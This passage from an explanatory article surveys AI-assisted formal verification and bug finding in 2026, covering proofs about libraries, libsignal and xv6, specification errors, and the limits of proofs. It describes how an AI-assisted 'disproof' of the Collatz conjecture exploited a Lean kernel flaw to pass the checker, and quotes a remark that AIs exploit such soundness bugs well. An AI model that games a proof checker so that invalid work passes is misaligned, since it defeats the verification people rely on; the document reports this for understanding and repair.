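| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |

For an informal proof, the model writes an argument in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules, and a step that doesn't work may point to a bug. Symbolic execution replaces the program's inputs with symbols and uses a solver to find values that lead to a failure. The 13 in the table overstates what symbolic execution found, because the model found those bugs by reading the code and the symbolic engine confirmed only two of them.

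With 21 bugs, the difference between 11 and 8 could easily be chance. The gain from knowing the rule is much larger, which suggests that a good specification helps find bugs even without a formal proof. The study also had an unusually good oracle, the repaired version of each program, which isn't available to someone looking for an unknown bug.

The researchers then used these methods to find new bugs. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reports that they found more than a hundred correctness violations in the eBPF verifier. One had let attackers gain extra privileges since 2020. The verifier assumed that a pointer is never zero, even when only 32 of its bits were compared, but those bits can all be zero in a valid 64-bit pointer. Another bug let any local user take full control of a Mac, and memory protection would not have stopped it. The researchers also found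 several dozen type safety violations in the Rust compiler, which in one case accepted a program that uses memory after freeing it.

Newer models do much better at reviewing code without being told the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory, since the newer models already knew about some of the old bugs. Even so, Mythos 5.2 missed six bugs that people had already found.

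## What has been proved about real programs?

Researchers have proved that an operating system kernel, a C compiler and parts of many widely used libraries meet exact specifications on every input the proofs cover. Until recently, such a proof took experts years, so very few programs had one. In the autumn of 2026, AI models wrote proofs about more than a hundred libraries within weeks.

### A loop that never overruns its array

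This C function fills an array with zeros:

```
void fill(int *a, int n) {
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        a[i] = 0;
        i = i + 1;
    }
}
```

A proof about it starts from a precondition, which the caller must guarantee, and a postcondition, which the function must then satisfy. The precondition here is that `n` is not negative and that `a` points to a block of at least `n` integers that the program may write to. The postcondition is that the first `n` elements are all 0 and that the function has changed nothing else in the program's memory.

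The loop can run any number of times, so the proof also needs a loop invariant that holds whenever the program reaches the loop's test. A suitable one is that `i` lies between 0 and `n`, the first `i` elements are 0, and nothing else has changed.

At the first test `i` is 0. The invariant holds because `n` is at least 0 and the function has not written anything yet.

Suppose the invariant holds at some test and the test succeeds. Then `i` is less than `n`, so the write to `a[i]` stays inside the array. After the write, the first `i` + 1 elements are 0, and adding 1 to `i` makes the invariant true again. The new `i` is at most `n`, so it cannot exceed the largest integer and wrap around.

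When the test fails, `i` is at least `n`. It is also at most `n` by the invariant, so `i` equals `n` and the first `n` elements are 0, as the postcondition requires. The test eventually fails because `n` − `i` shrinks by one on every pass.

None of these steps depends on the value of `n`, so the proof holds for an array of eight elements and for one of two billion. If the programmer had written `i <= n`, the proof would have failed at the write, because `i` could then equal `n`.

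But the proof covers only calls that satisfy the precondition. If another function passes an eight-element array and gives its length as ten, `fill` will overrun it. To rule out overruns in the whole program, somebody has to prove that every caller meets the precondition of every function it calls. In the Heartbleed bug, OpenSSL violated a copying function's precondition when it passed the function a length that an attacker had supplied.

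### From specification to machine instructions

A specification can leave out many details that a program must include. For example, "Set the first `n` elements to 0" doesn't specify the order in which to set them. The C function goes from left to right, and a compiler may turn it into machine instructions that clear eight elements at once. One description refines another if it allows only behavior that the other also allows, so the instructions refine the C code, and the C code refines the specification.

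To prove a refinement, researchers define which states of the two programs correspond. They then show that, from any pair of corresponding states, whenever the lower-level program takes a step, the higher-level one can take zero or more steps to reach a state that corresponds again. Refinements can be chained, so proving both links proves that the instructions refine the specification. The instructions therefore never write outside the array if the specification doesn't allow it.

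Confidentiality is harder to carry over from a specification to a program that implements it, because a specification that lets the program print either 0 or 1 also lets it print one bit of a secret key.

Proofs like these have too many steps for people to check reliably. Researchers write them for a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, in which every step must follow one of a few fixed rules. For example, one rule allows the conclusion *B* from the statements *A* and "*A* implies *B*". A small program checks that both statements have already been proved or assumed and have the right form. The program rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules.

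It therefore doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, which is why the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls proof scripts one of the best uses for language models. People still have to read the theorem's statement. Once the statement is right, in principle all that matters is that some proof of it exists, as the cryptography engineer Adam Langley (2026) observes in *We have proof automation now*.

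### seL4 and CompCert

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating system core that provides only a few basic services, such as controlling access to memory and passing messages between programs. In 2009 an Australian team finished proving in Isabelle that its C code refines an abstract specification, with a detailed design as an intermediate stage. One consequence is that the kernel never overruns a buffer. Later work extended the proof to the compiled instructions for one type of processor.

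The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Langley cites the team's retrospective, which found that the engineers spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the kernel. But by the team's account, nearly half of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

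The 2009 proof covered C code, so its users still had to trust a compiler. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France had been working on that problem since about 2005. Their compiler, CompCert, was one of the first big successes of software verification, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

CompCert turns C into assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, in about twenty passes. Each pass makes a limited change, such as replacing a calculation with its result when that result is always the same. CompCert's developers proved in Rocq that the output of each pass refines its input. Together these proofs show that any assembly code CompCert produces does only what the C program could have done.

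Some compiler passes are hard to prove correct directly, such as the one that decides which variables to keep in the processor's few registers, its fastest storage. In CompCert, an unproved program searches for a solution and a proved program checks it, much as Sun's solver and checker do for the Linux verifier.

CompCert's theorem applies only to C programs whose behaviour the language defines. Since C doesn't define what happens after a buffer overrun, the theorem guarantees nothing about a program that has one. CompCert won't add an overrun to a correct program, but it won't remove one the programmer wrote.

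Leroy estimated that the CompCert compiler had taken about three person-years of work by 2009. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, and gives this kind of effort as the reason so little software is verified.

### 239 fuzz tests turned into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, which tests each library with small programs that pass generated bytes to some of the library's functions. These programs already define what counts as a failure, so the researchers could turn them into specifications. Claude then tried to prove, for each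 program, that no input makes it fail.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers wrote into the code). No amount of fuzzing could establish this, because the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

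The guarantee applies to single-threaded programs that are compiled for RISC-V processors and contain all the library code they need. It assumes that the processor and Linux behave as the researchers' model describes, with a fixed amount of memory. Rocq checked every proof. Because the proofs are about the compiled instructions, nobody has to trust the compiler.

Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, as Tom Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. The proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

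Claude had to fix overruns in some libraries before it could prove those libraries free of them. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overrun in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In these cases the proof applies only to the repaired code, so anyone still running the old version has no guarantee.

Each theorem also covers only the functions that the test program calls, used the way the test program uses them. Another program could call the same function with a wrong length and overrun a buffer. The 123 libraries are only the successes, and Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove. OSS-Fuzz covers about 1,000 projects, and the ones with proofs may well be easier to prove than the rest.

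A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Claude also proved that zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, conforms to RFC 1950, the published description of the data format. This proof required a specification written for zlib in particular.

### Signal's encryption

In November, Google DeepMind published proofs about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The properties it proved are much more specific than the absence of crashes. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, list four:

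- **Handshake secrecy:** an outsider can't learn the key that two people agree on when they start a conversation.
- **Authentication:** each side is really communicating with the person it believes it is.
- **Forward secrecy:** an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the attacker loses access again once the two sides have exchanged fresh keys.

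Cryptographers had long studied the protocol, the set of rules for exchanging keys and messages, but a programmer can implement a sound protocol badly. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect guarantees about the protocol to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The proofs apply to instructions for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture that most phones use.

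The team used two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof treats encryption as unbreakable and shows that the protocol uses it properly. A computational proof lets the attacker do any calculation that takes a feasible amount of time, and shows that breaking the protocol would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. Both kinds assume that the underlying encryption is strong.

In a four-week project, models helped translate Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed each specification. Agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean accepted only if they proved the approved statements. The agents also flagged one percent of the code for people to look at again, according to DeepMind's account in Schneier (2026), *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*.

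The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of how the processor's instructions behave. These lines are 0.4% of the length of the proofs, but about three times the length of seL4's C code. A mistake in them could let Lean accept a theorem that doesn't mean what its readers think.

One way to test a specification is to check whether it excludes known errors. The researchers ran their system on older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities, and it identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. It found no new vulnerabilities in the current code. Detecting the known flaws is good evidence that the specification isn't empty, but it can't show that the specification covers attacks nobody has thought of.

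The proofs cover only the binary, a small program built from libsignal to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages, according to EconoTimes's *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists what was left out: group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation, and side channels, which are indirect leaks such as the time a calculation takes. WhatsApp uses the same protocol but its own software, so the proofs don't apply to it.

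### A whole process on an ordinary processor

Anthropic acknowledged that most people run the libraries in its study on x86 or ARM processors and with a different C library. At the end of October, the security firms Zellic and V12 published a first step towards proofs about such programs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof that covers a Linux process on a 64-bit x86 processor, from the system call that starts the program to the one that ends it.

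Much of the difficulty comes from code that the programmer never sees. To set up a C program before its `main` function begins, glibc, the usual C library on Linux, runs about ten times as many different instructions on x86 as the simpler library in Anthropic's study does on RISC-V. It also selects versions of common functions to suit the exact processor. The function `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the glibc version the researchers had to deal with, and 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the simpler library.

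By the theorem, every run that reaches `main` terminates and does what the specification requires. A run may instead crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, but the theorem limits what it can do before that happens, such as what it can print.

Leip assumes that the processor matches the one in the researchers' test machine, that Linux does not refuse the program's requests for memory, and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. The model handles only single-threaded programs that contain all their library code and load at a fixed address, so they lose some address randomization.

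This result is much narrower than Anthropic's or DeepMind's, since it concerns small demonstration programs. But the project began only in mid-September, and its processor model and glibc proofs should be reusable for other programs.

### Proofs about source code and about copies

Other projects in 2026 worked at a higher level of abstraction. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 theorems that AI agents proved about C functions in liblzma, a compression library. If callers meet the preconditions, these functions are memory-safe, and if the functions finish, their results match a mathematical model. Verifying one function, `lzma_decode`, took 1,595 agent sessions. People controlled the specifications throughout.

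A proof about liblzma's C source code would not have caught the backdoor that somebody planted in the library in 2024. The build scripts added it, so it was in the compiled library but not in the C functions. A proof about the finished binary would have had to account for the extra instructions.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) proved theorems about Lean copies of functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Agents rewrote the functions line by line, compared each copy with the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then wrote the proofs. By November they had covered 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

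The theorems hold for every input to the copies, but only testing checks that the copies match the program people run. If a copy differs from the original on some rare input, a theorem about the copy may be false of the original. Andrews and Zhang's method is very good at finding bugs, but it therefore gives a weaker guarantee than a proof about the binary.

### Is proof still only for small programs?

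In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification vastly cheaper and make it mainstream in software development. Verification clearly needs less human labour than it did. The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, and at that rate Anthropic's 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years.

This comparison makes the models look better than they are, because they write much longer proofs than people do. Comparing the human labor is fairer. Anthropic's report has fifteen authors, and the work took a few weeks. If all fifteen had worked on it full-time for four weeks, the 239 theorems would have taken little more than one person-year, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. However, this estimate leaves out the cost of running the models and any earlier work on tools, and a proof that a program never crashes establishes far less than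 a proof that it does exactly what its specification says.

xv6, a small operating system that MIT wrote for teaching, is a better match for seL4. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof, written with AI agents, about xv6's compiled kernel and some programs that run on it. The proof covers eight processor cores working at once, whereas the original seL4 proof covered only one. It takes 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of C and assembly, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code, which is about ten times seL4's ratio. The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 during the work, including some that would crash the kernel.

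A proof's length matters less if nobody has to read it, but Langley warns that a sufficiently complicated proof can make the checker use vast amounts of memory. Changing the code can also break a proof, and seL4's engineers had to structure their proofs so that repairs would not take too long. Langley thinks this may matter much less when a model can write the proof again.

Proof is no longer limited to a handful of programs, but each verified program is still small. xv6 has fewer lines of code than seL4, while the Linux kernel has tens of millions. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an analysis from April 2026, treats widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk targets, but describes even those as needing a lot of resources.

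Agents may be able to prove larger programs correct too. Preconditions and postconditions allow them to prove each function separately, so a program with ten times as many functions could need only about ten times as much proof. This works best when the functions are mostly independent. In an operating system, many functions share the same data, and the proof of each one may depend on invariants that all the others must preserve.

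Writing specifications has not become easier to the same extent. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. The results of 2026 fit this argument. Anthropic could cover 123 libraries because their fuzz tests already defined what counted as failure, while DeepMind needed experts to review every statement about a single library.

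In July 2025, engineers at the blockchain company category.xyz spent four person-weeks proving in Rocq that any transaction their system accepts will be able to pay its fees. The company guesses in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that agents could now do more than 95% of that proof. But the theorem was about a model of the system, and somebody would still have to write the model and decide that fees were the thing to worry about.

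The second half of Kleppmann's prediction, that proof will become a normal part of software development, is further from coming true. AI companies and specialists did most of this work, usually on other people's code. Microsoft is a partial exception, because its researchers worked with the team that maintains SymCrypt, the company's encryption library. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) announces the release of verified Rust code for two standard algorithms, ML-KEM and SHA-3, with the specifications and proofs.

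## What can still fail in a program that has been proved correct?

A program with a valid proof can still fail if its specification is wrong or if one of the proof's assumptions is false. Researchers who have attacked such programs have found many errors in the specifications and assumptions, but hardly any in the code that the proofs cover.

According to Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, the trusted computing base (everything a proof takes for granted) typically includes:

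- the logic, and the kernel that checks each step of the proof
- the specification, the exact statement of the theorem, and any axioms it relies on
- the tools that translate the program into the proof assistant's language
- whatever happens to the program afterwards, such as compilation
- the proof assistant's runtime, if the program runs on it

The operating system and the processor also belong on the list, since the program cannot run without them. Lean's elaborator, which translates what people write into the simpler language that the kernel checks, is a borderline case. An error there cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem, but it could result in the kernel checking a valid proof of a different theorem than the author intended.

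### Code without a theorem

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses and unpacks files, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. (A program that left all data unchanged would satisfy this theorem too, but other proofs cover the individual steps of the compression method.)

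The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip by a Claude agent. The post's author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up early on code it knew to be verified. The agent found that a 156-byte ZIP file could crash the program. A ZIP file lists the size of each packed file inside it, and lean-zip's archive parser requested that much memory without comparing the number with the real size of the ZIP file. The 156-byte file listed a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), so the program ran out of memory. The ordinary `unzip` program compares the two sizes first.

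Nothing had been proved about the archive parser, so no proof was wrong here. But a user who had heard that lean-zip was verified end to end would probably not have expected the parser to be unverified.

### Theorems that state the wrong thing

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, checks a C library of basic data structures with 169 small proofs, which cover more than 20,000 lines. Programmers write the specifications in C, and a tool checks every execution up to a certain size. Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year repeating these proofs with other tools (*Verifying Verified Code*, 2021). They found no new bugs in the library, but several in its specifications.

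One specification was supposed to accept a byte buffer only if it had memory attached or a capacity of zero, but it checked the buffer's length instead of its capacity. It would accept an empty buffer with a stated capacity of 100 bytes and no memory attached, and writing the first byte to that buffer would be a memory error. Nobody had noticed because other conditions in the proofs ensured that the memory was always there.

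Another specification checked a property only when a number was both less than *b* − 5 and at least *b* + 5. No number is both, so the tool never checked the property, possibly for years. After the researchers reported the first error, AWS reviewed its other proofs and found many similar problems.

A contradiction among a proof's assumptions is even worse, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) gives the example of a specification that requires a variable to be both 0 and 1. Most tools for the B method, a way of developing programs together with their proofs, will report it as "100% proven". Anyone who tries to write a program that meets the specification will discover the mistake, because no program can. But some security certificates require only a formal specification, not a formally developed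 program.

Errors of both kinds turned up in proofs about SP1 Hypercube, software that runs a program and produces cryptographic evidence that it ran correctly. SP1 imitates a RISC-V processor, and in October 2025 its maker, Succinct Labs, announced machine-checked proofs for 62 of the processor's instructions. Gunton, who published the results of a later review, counts complete and correct proofs for 51. The other 11 had these problems:

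| Problem | Instructions |
|---|---:|
| No theorem | 3 |
| Proof unfinished | 6 |
| Contradictory assumptions | 1 |
| Assumption that excludes valid cases | 1 |

Four of the six unfinished proofs also had the wrong specification. They compared instructions that load two or four bytes with an instruction that loads one. A copying mistake caused the contradiction by making a theorem assume that the same flag was both 0 and 1.

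There was a real bug in the jump instruction in the last row of the table. RISC-V computes the target of this jump by adding two numbers and then setting the last bit of the sum to zero. SP1 left out the second step. If the sum was 4,097, the program should have jumped to 4,096, but SP1 crashed. The theorem assumed that the sum was already divisible by four, which excluded every case where the missing step matters. A standard set of processor tests revealed the bug, and Succinct fixed it in the next release. Compilers almost never produce jumps with an odd sum, so the bug probably did little harm. The instruction with the contradictory assumptions had been implemented correctly.

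A language model found the contradiction and the wrong specifications by listing every theorem with its assumptions and judging whether they were reasonable. Models also make such mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that had to translate a deliberately false statement into Lean: if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, so the assumption was impossible and the false conclusion became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original.

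### The overrun in Lean's runtime

The attack on lean-zip also uncovered a buffer overrun in a C++ part of Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory and uses the first 24 for information about the array. It calculates the sum as a 64-bit number, which wraps around to 0 when it reaches 2<sup>64</sup>.

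Suppose a ZIP file claims to contain a file of 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes, the largest size that 64 bits can represent. The sum is then

24 + (2<sup>64</sup> − 1) = 2<sup>64</sup> + 23,

which wraps around to 23. The runtime therefore sets aside about 23 bytes, which isn't even enough for the information about the array. It then tries to read up to 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes into this space. The reading stops at the end of the real file, so whoever made the file controls how many bytes go past the end of the buffer.

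Every version of Lean 4 up to at least April 2026 had this error, and a five-line program can trigger it. It could affect any Lean program that lets a stranger choose the size of an array, no matter what the author has proved about the program.

The rest of the experiment found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105.8 million executions, and tried 48 handmade files based on known attacks on compression software.

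The proofs are probably only part of the reason the agent found no overruns in the proved code, because Lean is a memory-safe language. The agent also found none in the archive parser's own code, which had no proofs.

### CompCert under attack

The C compiler CompCert has withstood more testing than most verified programs. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah published results from Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared what the compiled versions did. They reported 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers.

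CompCert had bugs too. Errors in its unverified front end, the part that reads the C source, made it silently produce wrong code in six cases. For example, it treated the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, though it is always true because the right-hand side is either 0 or 1. CompCert had apparently used unsigned numbers, where −1 becomes 4,294,967,295.

Another error was in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has only 16 bits for a certain number, but the description left out this limit, so CompCert sometimes generated numbers that didn't fit. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected them.

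The researchers found none of the bugs in CompCert's optimizing passes that they had found in every other compiler they tested. Partly in response to their reports, CompCert's main developer verified more of the compiler. Csmith then found no more cases of wrong code in the development version in about six years of processor time.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) went through CompCert's assumptions one by one. Most of CompCert is written in Rocq's own language, and a tool has to translate it into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, before it can run. Users therefore have to trust this tool and the OCaml compiler. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no error in the tool that made CompCert produce wrong code.

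CompCert's version of C did not always match the official standard. In one example, a program has a three-byte array called `t`. Inside a function, a single line declares a new four-byte `t` and an array `s` of the same size as `t`. By the standard, `s` should have four bytes, but CompCert used the size of the old `t` and gave it three. If the function then copied the new `t` into `s`, it would write one byte past the end of `s`, even though the programmer had followed the C standard and all of CompCert's proofs were still valid.

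For a similar reason, one can't simply combine CompCert with the verified kernel seL4. Monniaux and Boulmé quote seL4's lead designer, Gernot Heiser, who points out that the two projects use different logics and may make different assumptions about C. He considers it safer to check the output of an ordinary compiler.

### Between the program and the network

Verified programs usually send messages and save files through code that nobody has verified. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Each system had a machine-checked proof. The team found 16 bugs: 11 in the thin layer between the verified code and the operating system, three in the verification tools, and two in the specifications. They found none in the verified protocols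 in more than eight months of looking, although unverified systems of this kind have many protocol bugs.

One system, Verdi, relied on a single call to the operating system to return a client's complete request. If only part had arrived, the server could crash. A client could also put a line break and a second command inside a record's name. The server would then carry out the second command and give wrong answers to later requests.

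Another system, Chapar, used an algorithm designed for reliable networks but sent its messages over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat them. A repeated message could replace a new value with an old one.

Two of the bugs in the verification tools were especially serious, because they could make a tool accept an incorrect program.

The layer where most of the bugs occurred is usually only a few hundred lines long, so testers can concentrate on it. The researchers built a toolkit that tests this layer, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. However, they deliberately didn't look for bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, so their results don't show whether those can be trusted.

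### A forged proof

Proof checkers have errors too. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate that Rocq has had about one critical bug a year. They weren't very worried, because CompCert's developers had no wish to deceive anyone. A developer would have to trigger a checker bug by accident in a way that let through a wrong optimization, and inspection and testing would both have to miss the mistake.

That argument is weaker when the author of a proof, human or machine, is looking for anything the checker will accept. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, although it was invalid.

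Lean's kernel had failed to check part of the definitions of certain nested data types. This was normally harmless, because Lean's front end catches the mistake before the definition reaches the kernel. But Lean also allows metaprograms, which run inside Lean while it processes a file and usually help to construct proofs. A malicious metaprogram could send a faulty definition directly to the kernel, derive a contradiction from it, and then prove anything. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the flaw to prove that 0 = 1, and Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms.

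The forged disproof also passed Nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language. According to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug kept it from checking the type name in a certain kind of expression. The proof put such an expression in the part that the kernel skipped. Nanoda's bug had been fixed about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so the forgery passed only an outdated copy.

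On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour, and Lean (2026) dates the corrected release to the same day. Six days earlier, the developers had released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both bugs needed a malicious metaprogram, but only the Collatz flaw affected the recommended procedure for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

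Brossard quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". But proofs that don't exploit such a bug can still be valid, and anyone can recheck them with the corrected kernel, which takes only computing time. An error in a specification is harder to deal with, because a person has to notice it first.

Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a different Lean bug, reported in September, in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. If someone asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Someone could use the two results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from there "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

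This time the problem was not in the kernel. The trick works only if the proof uses `native_decide`, a command that lets Lean run compiled code and trust the result. Lean lists the use of this command among a theorem's dependencies, so a careful reader can spot it. The developers fixed the function's memory error about three hours after the report, and the mismatch between the two versions after five days.

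### The processor and the memory

Proofs about machine instructions rely on a model of the processor, which usually describes what each instruction does to the registers and memory. Real hardware has other effects, and attackers have used them. The best-known examples are Spectre, disclosed in 2018, and Rowhammer, described in 2014.

Spectre can get around a correct bounds check:

```
if (i < n)
    y = b[64 * a[i]];
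```

To save time, a processor often guesses the result of a test like `i < n` and continues before the test finishes. If `i` is too large and the processor guesses wrong, it briefly reads past the end of `a` and uses the value it finds there to choose an element of `b`. It then detects the mistake and discards the results. By the rules of the model, the read never happened, but the chosen part of `b` is now in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker who can measure which part of `b` loads fastest can work out the secret value.

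A proof that this code never reads outside `a` is correct in the model, but the attacker still learns what lies beyond the array. The AWS library that Priya and colleagues studied contains special instructions to prevent such attacks. One of their tools couldn't handle these instructions, so they had to omit the affected proofs when using it.

Rowhammer changes memory without writing to it. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in closely packed rows, and reading certain rows over and over can disturb the charges in a neighbouring row and flip some of its bits. In the account record with Wilhelmina's name, flipping a single bit of `is_admin` from 0 to 1 would make her an administrator, even if every program on the machine had been proved never to write there.

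### Two old objections and a reply

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that verification would never do for programs what proof does for mathematics. Mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use the theorem in their own work. Nobody would do this for a long and tedious proof about a program. Real programs also keep changing, and their specifications are complicated. The three computer scientists predicted that a programmer who submitted 20,000 lines of code to an automatic verifier would always get the answer "NOT VERIFIED".

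James Fetzer raised a more fundamental objection in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that no proof can establish how a physical machine will behave. He accepted proofs about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not proofs about the programs that carry them out.

Peter Ladkin (2019) argued in a message to a mailing list on system safety that if a specification is always true, one step of logic proves that any program meets it, including one that runs on real hardware. So verification can't be impossible in principle. This refutes Fetzer's wording, but the proof is as easy as that of SP1's theorem with the contradictory assumptions, and it doesn't help anyone who wants a useful guarantee.

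*Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article, objected that he had misunderstood the purpose of verification, which was never to provide an absolute guarantee. For anyone who wants absolute safety, this concedes his main point. Gunton describes verification as a way to reduce what people must trust to a short list of components that they can then examine closely.

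There is strong evidence that proofs leave fewer places for errors. Researchers thoroughly searched CompCert's optimizing passes, the three systems' protocols and lean-zip's compression code, and found no errors in them. Ordinary software comparable to CompCert and the three protocols had many. Even Richard Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper, ran a post on his blog, *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), that quotes the Csmith researchers' remark about CompCert's "apparent unbreakability".

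The claim that people can list and check the remaining places where a proved program can fail is less secure. Theorem statements are on Gunton's list, but about seven months passed between Succinct's announcement and the published account of what was wrong with its theorems. The list may also be short only because some items on it, such as the Linux kernel, are enormous. It can also be incomplete. Before Rowhammer, hardly anyone would have thought to list the assumption that reading one row of memory leaves the next row unchanged.

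De Millo and colleagues were too pessimistic about proofs that nobody reads, since a small program can check them. But people still have to read the specifications, and for that the social process they described is as necessary as ever. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, argue that formal verification is compatible with this process and should make it easier. The forged Collatz disproof is an example of formal verification and the social process working together. Kumar published it, Gopinathan found the flaw, de Moura wrote a fix, and a colleague reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, all within a few days.

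## Does making a system safer make it less useful?

The security researcher Gene Spafford said that the only truly secure computer is switched off, set in concrete and locked in a guarded, lead-lined room, "and even then I have my doubts". *Gene Spafford*, a collection of quotations, traces the remark to A. K. Dewdney's column in *Scientific American* in March 1989. People often repeat it as if it showed that making a system safer always makes it less useful.

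The remark shows much less than that. A computer in concrete can't spread a virus, but the field's definition of security includes availability to authorized users, and nobody can use this computer. Switching a system off can also be dangerous, as with the pump that cools a reactor. The remark also describes an extreme, and it doesn't follow that a slightly safer computer must be slightly less useful. Repairing FFmpeg's old overrun didn't make it less useful to viewers, because real videos don't have 65,536 slices in a frame.

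Making a system safer starts to make it less useful only once designers have removed the flaws that benefit nobody. The strongest argument that this trade-off is severe begins with the features that make computers useful.

### Sharing spreads infections

Cohen (1987) names three properties that matter for protection against viruses: users share programs and files, people who receive information can pass it on, and a computer can treat any data as instructions, which Cohen calls general interpretation. If Alice shares a program with Bob, and Bob shares one with Carol, a virus in Alice's program can reach Carol even if Alice and Carol share nothing directly. The virus can eventually reach everyone connected by such a chain.

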